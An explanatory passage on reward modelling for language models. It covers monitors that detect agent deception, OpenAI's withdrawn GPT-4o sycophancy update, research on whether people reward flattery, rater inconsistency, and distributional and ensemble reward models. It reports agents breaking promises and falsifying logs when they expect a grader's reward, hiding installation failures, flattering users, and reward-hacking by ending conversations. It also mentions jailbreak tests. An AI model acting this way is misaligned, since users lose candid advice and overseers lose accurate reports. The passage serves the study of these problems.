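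Training may also make an agent more responsive to what it expects a grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late checkpoint from one model's reinforcement learning. The researchers made one version of each checkpoint believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the organisation's leaders demanded honesty. They made another version believe that the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders demanded that the task be finished. The early checkpoint broke an explicit promise 40% of the time under the first belief and 24% under the second. The gap was much wider for the late checkpoint, which broke its promise only 9% of the time under the second belief. A second test, on falsifying logs, showed a similar pattern. Lang and colleagues' theorem doesn't require the agent to have beliefs about the rater, but an agent with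 such beliefs could find what she overlooks faster than it would by trial and error. The experiment didn't involve human raters or vary what a grader could see, so it is only indirect evidence about partial observation.

When raters can't watch everything an agent does, another model might be able to. Li and colleagues train a monitor alongside the agent. It reads the full record of what the agent did and either describes a deception or reports that there was none. A fixed verifier, also a language model, then checks the claim. The monitor gains c points for exposing a real deception, gets zero for correctly reporting that there was none, and loses c points for anything else. The agent receives a penalty whenever the verifier confirms a deception. In the installation example, hiding a failure raises the agent's apparent return by 1.4, so with perfect detection any penalty above 1.4 would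 outweigh that gain.

Li and colleagues prove that honest behaviour is the only stable result if the verifier is perfect and the penalties are large enough. A correct report beats an incorrect one by at least c points, so two errors smaller than c/2 can't reverse their order. A fallible verifier therefore also works if the average error in its scores is always less than c/2 and the penalties meet a correspondingly stricter condition.

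In tests on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in a role-playing task by 26.0% more than the best alternative. It also improved the rate of success without deception by 15.3% in question answering and 39.8% in online shopping. The gains persisted when the monitor was a weaker model than the agent. The method assumes that a complete record exists, which is reasonable for an agent that installs software because a computer can log every command, including the ones that discard errors.

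## The GPT-4o update withdrawn for flattery in April 2025

Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can mark a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. When OpenAI trains on these clicks, the users act as raters, although they pass no screening test and follow no guidelines. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that it had trained partly on such clicks. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people. Excessive agreement or flattery by an AI system is usually called *sycophancy*. OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

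### What changed in training

GPT-4o's training used several rewards at once. OpenAI says it chooses them by considering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its published guidelines for model behaviour), and whether users like them. The weight given to each reward also affects the result.

The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial to OpenAI by itself, but its early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

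An example with invented numbers, since OpenAI did not publish its weights, shows how changes that look harmless separately could have this effect. Suppose a candid answer and a flattering one are equally likely at the start, and the combined reward favours the candid one by 0.6. At β = 0.1, the trained policy gives the flattering answer 0.2% of the time. A change that cuts the candid answer's lead by 0.3 raises this to 5%, which testers might miss. Two such changes raise it to 50%, and three raise it to 95%.

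### Tests, release and rollback

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process didn't test for sycophancy. The company trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

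The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both used much the same information. The test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training teaches a model to earn more thumbs-up clicks by flattering people, a test that counts those clicks will record an improvement.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly. Besides flattering users, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

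OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, to invite some users to try certain models before release, and to announce even subtle updates. In its first post, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback. This would help with advice that people come to regret, but not with advice that harms someone else or leaves a user satisfied but mistaken.

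### What a thumbs-up leaves out

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that she will resign tomorrow to start a business, and it calls the plan courageous. She clicks thumbs-up. She may have found the answer useful, or she may just have enjoyed the compliment, and the click doesn't show which. She also clicks before anyone knows how the business will do. Collecting more clicks of this kind would not show why users liked the answers or how their plans turned out.

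Ordinary preference datasets have similar gaps. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), they often include a timestamp and sometimes an unreliable rater identifier, but usually leave out the rater's state of mind and what they had seen earlier. A tired or upset rater might welcome reassurance that they would find cloying on another day.

The incident fits the pattern of a proxy reward that omits something important, but it also involved bad weighting. OpenAI says it already had a reward that restrained sycophancy. The update made that reward count for less, much as the restaurant manager in Cross and colleagues' example valued customer satisfaction but gave it up for more meals.

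The incident is weak evidence about what caused the flattery. The account comes from OpenAI itself, which qualified it with words such as "likely" and "may". It changed several things at once and has published no experiment that separates their effects. A proper test would be to train the model with and without the thumbs reward, keep everything else the same, and count the flattering answers from each version.

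The closest published experiment is in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which used "Love" reactions from a chatbot's users as a reward. The researchers randomly assigned users to the existing model or to one of two versions trained with different weights on this reward, and each version answered at least a million prompts. A weight of 0.1 increased Love reactions by 9.73%. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. The version with the higher weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily, which the researchers describe as reward hacking. The experiment shows that training on user reactions can change a deployed model's personality, though a bubbly tone is different from agreeing with a user's bad decision.

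### Whether people reward flattery

Well before the GPT-4o update, researchers suspected that human feedback encouraged sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and fitted a logistic model to predict the raters' choices from these labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

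Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers had selected each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, so ordinary flattery would probably do worse. They also asked people to choose between answers, but these raters could not look anything up and were not the users who held the misconceptions. That part of the study therefore measures whether raters can spot a convincing falsehood more than whether they like being agreed with.

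Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling, with n up to 32, made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 came to repeat the poem mistakes more often and to give more praise to arguments that users said they liked. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't have been its only source.

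*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) further weakens the case against preference data. It examined three datasets, including Anthropic's, and took account of whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Preferred answers validated the user somewhat more on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that the data can reward undue agreement in particular areas but do not uniformly encourage flattery.

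Experiments on users find a clearer preference for agreement, at least when the alternative is criticism. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied advice about personal conflicts. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. In both experiments, participants rated the endorsing version's answers about 9% higher in quality (0.64 and 0.46 points respectively on a seven-point scale). They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

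The peer-reviewed version, published in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), added an experiment that varied whether participants thought a person or an AI system had written the reply. The table gives the effect of an endorsing reply relative to a critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
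| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI source | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

A reward built from these people's ratings would favour the replies that made them less willing to apologise. This looks harmful in the imagined conflicts, because outside readers had found the participants at fault. In the live chats, nobody had heard the other side, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured only what people intended immediately afterwards, not what they did later.

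A reward model trained only on people's choices would also miss why they prefer an agreeable chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and pick one to continue with. They picked the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice had given the most useful advice.

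Other experiments suggest that people dislike coldness more than they like flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an "objective" chatbot lower than an ordinary one for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26), but their ratings of the ordinary chatbot and two sycophantic ones did not differ significantly. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings rose from critical replies to neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell as the replies became more flattering. In most conditions, people found the most flattering replies less warm.

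So whether raters prefer a flattering answer depends on what it is compared with. Training could therefore produce more flattery than anyone wants. If most comparisons set a supportive answer against a critical one, a reward model could learn that more support is always better. Optimisation would then push the policy towards gushing answers that few raters had judged. This would be an extremal Goodhart effect, but whether it happened to GPT-4o is unknown. It is equally possible that users enjoyed the flattery at first and then tired of it, which would fit OpenAI's admission that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

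### Whether a recorded choice is a preference

All this assumes that a rating expresses a real preference, even if a shallow one. Ghafouri and colleagues question that assumption by checking whether raters agree with themselves. They used two datasets in which people give scores instead of choosing between answers. In PRISM, people rate chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful it would be to answer a request. The researchers compared each person's scores for very similar items and counted a gap of 15 points or more, on a scale of about 100, as inconsistent.

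By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is uncertain, because the rate was 55% in a robustness check on a much larger pool of pairs. In PluriHarms, one person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version of the same request 0.

In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs involved the same prompt and the same answer from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as *non-attitudes*, where the rater had no real view to report. One person had rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classified another 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For example, a noncommittal answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good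 role model might seem balanced one day and evasive the next. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

These are the researchers' interpretations, and they examined only inconsistent pairs, so the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are overall. PRISM's raters were also scoring turns within longer conversations. A rater might reasonably give a greeting a lower score after a frustrating exchange. That rater would have a preference, and the missing conversation would be hidden context.

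Ghafouri and colleagues found that 18.6% of harmfulness verdicts changed when they excluded the less consistent raters, but they used a different measure of consistency for this result. For each harm theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they compared the spread of a person's ratings with the spread in random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of raters rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest. In simulated panels of five raters, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half took part, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The researchers don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

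This measure may penalise good judgement. A theme contains both mild and serious requests, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between them will give more varied ratings than one who calls everything dangerous. That could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Discarding raters on this basis would be risky, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

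Their case for repeating questions is stronger. They suggest showing each rater 5–8% of items twice, with at least 20 others in between. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. Developers could then give less weight to a rater's answers if they vary at random, or improve the questions if the answers vary with the wording. But repetition would not expose a taste for flattery, because someone who likes every compliment gives consistent ratings.

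## A reward model that predicts a range of scores

Asking raters the same question twice shows how stable their answers are, but only for the items they see again. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, which needs no extra questions. The reward model predicts a range of scores for each output instead of a single score, and a wide range suggests that hidden context affects how much people like the output. The range is supposed to reflect disagreement variance, not epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty calls for other tools, such as training several reward models and penalising outputs on which they differ.

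### How choices reveal a range

Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions of such a *distributional reward model*. The mean-and-variance version predicts a normal distribution for each output, with mean μ and spread (standard deviation) σ. If the scores of outputs A and B are independent draws from their distributions, then

P(A over B) = Φ( [μ(A) − μ(B)] / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's actual choice.

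Suppose a refusal's score has mean 0 and spread 0.5, while the score of a harmful but informative answer has mean 0.5 and spread 1.5. The formula gives the harmful answer a 62% chance of winning. The loss is 0.47 if the rater chose the harmful answer and 0.98 if the rater chose the refusal.

Raters never report a spread, so the model has to infer it from how much an output's win rate depends on what it is compared with. Suppose one output has a mean score of −2 and another has a mean of 2, each with a spread of 0.5. A third output with a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.5 beats the first 99.8% of the time and the second 0.2% of the time. If the third output's spread is 3 instead, it beats the first 74% of the time and the second 26% of the time. The model therefore assigns a wide range to an output that often loses to poor outputs and often beats excellent ones.

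The categorical version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, which in the experiments were ten values from 0 to 1. Its loss is

−ln [ sum over i and j of p(uᵢ given A) · p(uⱼ given B) · w ]

where A is the output that the rater preferred, and w is 1 if uᵢ is the higher score, ½ if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. This version can represent an output that half of raters love and half hate, whereas a normal distribution has only one peak. To stabilise training, the researchers added a small bonus for spreading probability over many scores, which may itself have widened the predicted ranges.

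Both versions treat the two scores in a comparison as independent, although both come from the same rater. This can make the predicted ranges too narrow. Suppose raters told to value helpfulness dislike two similar refusals, while raters told to value harmlessness like them both. Each refusal should have a wide range, so the formula predicts that raters will choose each one about half the time. But every rater might choose the better-written one, and to fit those choices the model would have to narrow the ranges.

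The method did work in a small simulation, where Siththaranjan and colleagues numbered the outputs from 0 to 1. Each output below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number. Each output from 0.8 upwards had a utility of either twice its number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss, so its mean utility still equalled its number. The distributional model predicted wide ranges for these upper outputs. An ordinary reward model followed the Borda count, which ranks the top output level with output 0.45, even though the top output has a mean utility of 1.

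### How much hidden context a dataset contains

The predicted ranges also give a summary of a whole dataset:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average predicted variance)

This number lies between 0 and 1. If the outputs' means have a variance of 3 and the scores of a typical output have a variance of 1, r² is 0.75. The remaining 0.25 is the share of variation that the model attributes to hidden context.

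To test r², the researchers needed data in which they knew what was hidden. They used Anthropic's public dataset, which has separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. Most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, so a reward model could infer from the prompt which standard applied. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the original standard, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with the raters.

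They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each set of labels.

| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave the combined labels the lowest r², as they should. But a single value is hard to interpret, since 0.53 is the result for combined labels in one version and for harmlessness labels alone in the other. A developer who suspects hidden context would need to compare the value with one from a similar dataset that has none. Like agreement rates, r² can't distinguish differences in what raters want from lapses in attention.

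### A cautious score for attack prompts

Developers who have a range of scores can choose which part of it to optimise. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a low *quantile*. The 0.01 quantile is the score that an output falls below 1% of the time, which for a normal distribution is μ − 2.33σ. In the earlier example, it is −1.16 for the refusal and −2.99 for the harmful answer, so the refusal now scores higher despite its lower mean. Using a low quantile is a form of *pessimism*, which means lowering an output's reward when its score is uncertain or disputed.

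The researchers tested this on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering a harmful request. They used 187 pairs of answers from an earlier study, in which either ChatGPT or Claude answered safely and the other did not. A reward model failed on a pair if it scored the unsafe answer higher. The researchers also used the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data to check how often each reward model agreed with raters about which answer was more helpful.

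| Reward model | Training labels | Unsafe answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, average score | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, 0.01 quantile | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
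| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range did not help by itself. Both distributional models did worse than the ordinary model trained on the same labels when scored by their averages, and the whole improvement came from switching to the low quantile. The switch reduced the categorical model's failures from 60 pairs to 25, compared with 47 for the ordinary model. The mean-and-variance model still failed on 38 pairs after the switch, which is not clearly better than 47 in a sample of this size, and its helpfulness accuracy fell by two points as a result of the switch. The categorical model's accuracy did not fall, though it was already two points below the ordinary model's.

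According to the paper's abstract, the method "significantly reduces subsequent jailbreak vulnerability", but the researchers only scored existing answers and did not train a policy. Training against a low quantile could push a policy towards outputs whose spread of scores the reward model underestimates. The problem was also partly artificial, since the researchers had to remove a clue from the original prompts. Developers who know which instructions each rater followed can train separate helpfulness and harmlessness models and combine them explicitly. The low quantile is for cases where nobody recorded the instructions or raters interpreted the same instructions differently.

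### The scale that comparisons leave open

Suppose output A has mean 1, output B has mean 0, and both have a spread of 1. Then A wins 76% of comparisons. If the means and spreads were ten times as large, A would still win 76%, because the factor of ten cancels in the formula. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that choices therefore do not determine the means and spreads. Multiplying them all by the same positive constant, or adding a constant to every mean, leaves every choice probability unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the scaling problem because it assumes that the noise in choices has a fixed size.

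In the categorical version, training constrains the scores even less. The loss depends only on which of two scores is higher, so a developer could widen the gap between the top two scores without changing any predicted choice. That would change the means and variances but not the order of the quantiles.

A single scaling factor doesn't affect r² or change how cautious scores rank the outputs, so the jailbreak results don't depend on it. It does matter when training a policy, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. It also matters if a developer compares spreads from two models or rejects every output below a fixed score.

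The ambiguity is more serious when there are many prompts, because raters compare only answers to the same prompt. As with a Bradley-Terry model, adding 10 to every score for half of the prompts would not change any predicted comparison. But it would move r² close to 1 if r² were calculated over all the outputs together.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with *anchors*, which are labels recording whether a single output's utility exceeds each of two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. They amount to calling the output bad, normal or good. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which Φ equals the probabilities of passing the lower and the higher threshold. Then

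σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σ · z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an output passes the lower one with probability 0.84 and the upper one with probability 0.5. Φ equals 0.84 at about 1 and 0.5 at 0. The thresholds are 2 apart, so the spread is 2/(1 − 0) = 2, and the mean is −1 + 2 × 1 = 1. The lower threshold alone would not determine the mean and spread, because a probability of 0.84 also fits a mean of 0 with a spread of 1, or a mean of 4 with a spread of 5.

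Small errors in the estimated chances matter. If the chance of passing the higher threshold were estimated at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the calculated spread would be about 2.7 and the mean about 1.7. Thresholds provide little information if they are very close together or if nearly every output passes or fails them. Fang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error that depends mainly on the size of the smaller of the two datasets, so having many comparisons can't make up for having too few anchors.

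The theory was tested in a simulation with known means and spreads. The anchored model recovered both, unlike models trained only on comparisons. It still did better than the unanchored version when 40% of the anchor labels were wrong.

### Anchors made by another model

Preference datasets usually lack labels of this kind, so Fang and colleagues generated them. They took scores from Skywork, an open reward model, and from two DeepSeek-V4 language models that rated each answer on six qualities, including factual correctness and completeness. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each source's scores. For the comparisons, they trained on the share of votes each answer received, which preserved information about split votes.

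The table shows the accuracy of reward models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model picks the better answer. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers.

| Training data and model size | Bradley-Terry | Mean-and-variance, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
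|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.6% |

Anchors helped most where the other models were weak, and made almost no difference in the last row. They also made little difference on a benchmark of human preferences, where the 8B model trained on MultiPref scored 60.9% without anchors and between 60.5% and 61.3% with them.

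Some of the gain on RewardBench may come from imitating a stronger judge. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on that test, well above every model in the table. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores only 81.7%, lower than two of the models trained with its labels. A good control would give the same labels to an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but Fang and colleagues gave their baselines only the comparisons.

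It is also doubtful that these anchors can help the model learn how much people disagree. The proof assumes that anchor labels vary from one occasion to the next as raters' opinions do, and in the simulation they did. But a single judge run without randomness always gives an answer the same mark. If it gave the coriander soup three out of five, the anchors would always place the soup between the thresholds, which implies a narrow range even though the customers' scores are all ones and fives. The split votes in the comparisons would still favour a wide range, so the two parts of the loss would conflict. One model's labels can set a zero point and a unit, but measuring disagreement between people requires labels from several of them. Developers could collect these by asking each rater whether an answer is bad, normal or good.

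Unlike Siththaranjan and colleagues, Fang and colleagues also trained policies. They optimised a 1-billion-parameter policy against reward models trained on MultiPref and scored the results with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score soon fell with the unanchored mean-and-variance model, as it did with a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority verdicts, so predicting a range evidently did not prevent overoptimisation by itself. The gold score held up with the anchored models.

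The anchored models also did best in best-of-n, with n up to 64. Choosing by a lower quantile gave better gold scores than choosing by a higher one, which is the most direct evidence that caution improves the outputs people would receive. But experiments with a single gold model, including this one, can't show whether caution serves people who disagree.

### Quantiles and repeated samples

Developers who have numerical ratings can predict quantiles directly, as Dorka does in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024). To estimate a 0.1 quantile, quantile regression penalises an estimate that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. This makes the best estimate the score that a tenth of ratings fall below. For the coriander soup, the 0.1 quantile is one and the 0.9 quantile is five. The ratings supply the scale, so developers don't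 need anchors, although raters may still use it differently.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, object that predicted quantiles can come out in the wrong order and that extreme ones are unstable. The instability is a problem for cautious scoring, which relies on an extreme quantile. They instead use diffusion, a technique from image generators. A frozen language model converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers. Guided by those numbers, a small network starts from random noise and removes it in ten steps, leaving a set of scores. Repeating the noise removal from new random noise 32 times gives 32 samples, which can cluster around several different values.

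Wang and colleagues trained their main model on 569,000 examples with ratings for some of 19 qualities. It averaged 66.2 across six benchmark scores, compared with 64.1 for a quantile model of similar size from Dorka and 64.3 for the ordinary reward model that supplied its frozen language model. Another ordinary model of about the same size scored 76.9, so predicting a distribution does not remove the need for a strong model and good data. Drawing more samples improves accuracy but takes more computation. On RewardBench 2, accuracy was 56.5% with one sample per answer and 65.6% with 32.

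Wang and colleagues also compared the predicted ranges with real disagreement, using HelpSteer2 answers that several people had rated from 0 to 4. The helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of answers. They measured fit partly by Wasserstein distance, the average distance predicted ratings would have to move to match the human ones. For helpfulness, this was 0.80 points for the diffusion model and 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every answer. For correctness, the figures were 0.85 and 1.02, but the baseline did slightly better on two other measures. The test included only simple baselines, so it doesn't show that diffusion captures disagreement better than a mean-and-variance or quantile model would.

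The diffusion model predicted several separate clusters of helpfulness scores for 37.6% of answers on which people's ratings differed by at most one point. This rose to 55.5% when the ratings differed by two or more points, and to 63.2% when they included both low and high scores. The trend is in the right direction, but predicting several clusters is a poor way to flag answers people disagree on. If these rates hold across the dataset, the ratings for an answer with several predicted clusters have about a 53% chance of differing by two points or more, compared with 43% for an answer picked at random.

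The range was more useful for identifying doubtful decisions than for changing them. Letting the model abstain on the 30% of pairs where its samples overlapped most raised its accuracy on a helpfulness benchmark from 80.8% on all pairs to 88.1% on those it judged. An ordinary reward model could also abstain when two scores are close, so some of this gain may not require a range. When the model had to choose every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each average score improved best-of-n accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points in every setting.

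A policy that Wang and colleagues trained with their reward model scored 74.8 on a chat benchmark, compared with 73.6 for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model behind the frozen encoder. Their default reward is the average of the samples, so this result is evidence about the new design and not about the effect of caution.

### When a minority values an output highly

A low quantile penalises disagreement whatever its cause. In the jailbreak test this is what developers want, since the low end of the range stands for raters who were told to avoid harm. It is less desirable in the college example, where the grant information is worth −1 to 80% of students and +20 to the rest. The 0.01 quantile is −1 for including the information and 0 for leaving it out, so a cautious reward favours leaving it out even if the model has learned the true distribution perfectly. The result would be the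 same if 98% of students gained 20 and the other 2% lost 1, because the 0.01 quantile is negative whenever more than 1% of students are worse off with the information.

A milder penalty doesn't necessarily help. The grant information has a mean utility of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 8.4, so subtracting more than 0.38 standard deviations makes its score negative. Wang and colleagues used a factor of 0.4, which would be just enough to exclude it.

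The veto is useful when the minority would be harmed. If an answer mildly pleases 95% of users and badly hurts the other 5%, an ordinary reward model could favour it, while the 0.01 quantile would give it a low score. If the answer hurt only 0.5% of users, they would be too few to affect that quantile.

The cautious choice also depends on which option is given a value of zero, and comparisons can't justify picking one over the other. The calculation above gives zero to leaving the information out, for every student. Giving zero to including it instead would describe the same preferences, because the difference between the two options stays the same for each student. Leaving it out would then be worth +1 to most students and −20 to the poorer ones, so the cautious choice would be to include it.

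A fitted mean-and-variance model has the same problem. With only these two outputs, it can match the 20% win rate by giving the wide range to either one. If including the information has a spread of 1 and leaving it out has none, the 0.01 quantiles are −3.17 for including it and 0 for leaving it out, which favours leaving it out. If the spreads are swapped, the quantiles are −0.84 for including it and −2.33 for leaving it out, which favours including it. Comparisons with other outputs could help show which of the two has the wide range.

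Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend reading the outputs with the widest ranges to find out what divides the raters. If answers about the grant had unusually wide ranges, the company would have a reason to start asking its customers about family income.

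## Ensembles of reward models and penalties for uncertainty

Developers can measure epistemic uncertainty, which a distributional reward model isn't designed to capture, by training several reward models (an *ensemble*) and checking how closely their scores agree.

The reward models in an ensemble usually start from the same pretrained language model and learn from the same comparisons. They differ only in the random seed, which sets the order of the training data and the initial weights of the layer that produces the score. The models give an output similar scores when the comparisons determine what its score should be, but their scores spread out when the output is unlike anything in the data, because each model may extrapolate differently.

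### Three ways to combine the scores

A policy needs a single reward for each output, so developers have to combine the members' scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

- *Mean*: the average score.
- *Worst case*: the lowest score.
- *Uncertainty-weighted*: the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

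Suppose eight members of a ten-member ensemble score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −2. The mean is 1.2, the minimum is −2 and the variance is 2.84, so with λ = 0.5 the third rule gives −0.22. If all ten members score a rival answer at 1, the mean rule favours the disputed answer and the other two rules favour the rival. Those two rules are forms of pessimism, but the mean rule is not, because one member that wildly overrates an output can still raise the average.

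The pessimistic rules work only if the members share a zero point, which comparisons don't determine. If one member's scores were 10 lower than the others', the minimum would always be that member's score, and the ensemble would behave like a single model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, calls this step crucial and often overlooked.

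Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with a gold model in place of human raters, as Gao and colleagues had done. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the main ensembles had five members with 44 million parameters each. They used one condition with all labels correct and another in which they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between raters.

In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were correct, and by 70–75% when a quarter of them were wrong. The gold score never started to fall under either pessimistic rule, but it did under the mean rule when the labels were noisy.

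Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The pessimistic rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which barely lowered the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. The variance between the members' scores helps to explain the difference. With noisy labels, it grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy maximised the mean, but by only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. So without the variance penalty, the policy was moving towards outputs on which the members disagreed.

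Four or five reward models captured most of the benefit, but each one still has to be trained and run. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the computation by giving one reward model three separate output layers. This model's gold scores were similar to those of three full reward models, and it needed one pass through the training data, while each full model had three.

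### One formula behind the three rules

Coste and colleagues chose λ by trial and error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, recover all three rules from one formula:

combined reward = −β · ln E[exp(−r/β)]

Here r is a member's score, E is the average over members and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty.

The formula gives the lowest combined reward that an imagined adversary can reach by changing the members' weights. The combined reward is the weighted average score plus a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the equal ones. The adversary minimizes it by multiplying each weight by exp(−r/β) and rescaling. In the example with ten members and β = 1, this raises the total weight on the two low scorers from 20% to 93%. The average score falls to −1.73, the penalty adds 1.27, and the combined reward is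 −0.46.

The three rules appear as β changes:

1. When β is large, exp(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β + r²/(2β²).
2. Averaging this over the members, taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, plus smaller terms. This is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β).
3. As β grows without limit, the variance term disappears and leaves the mean.
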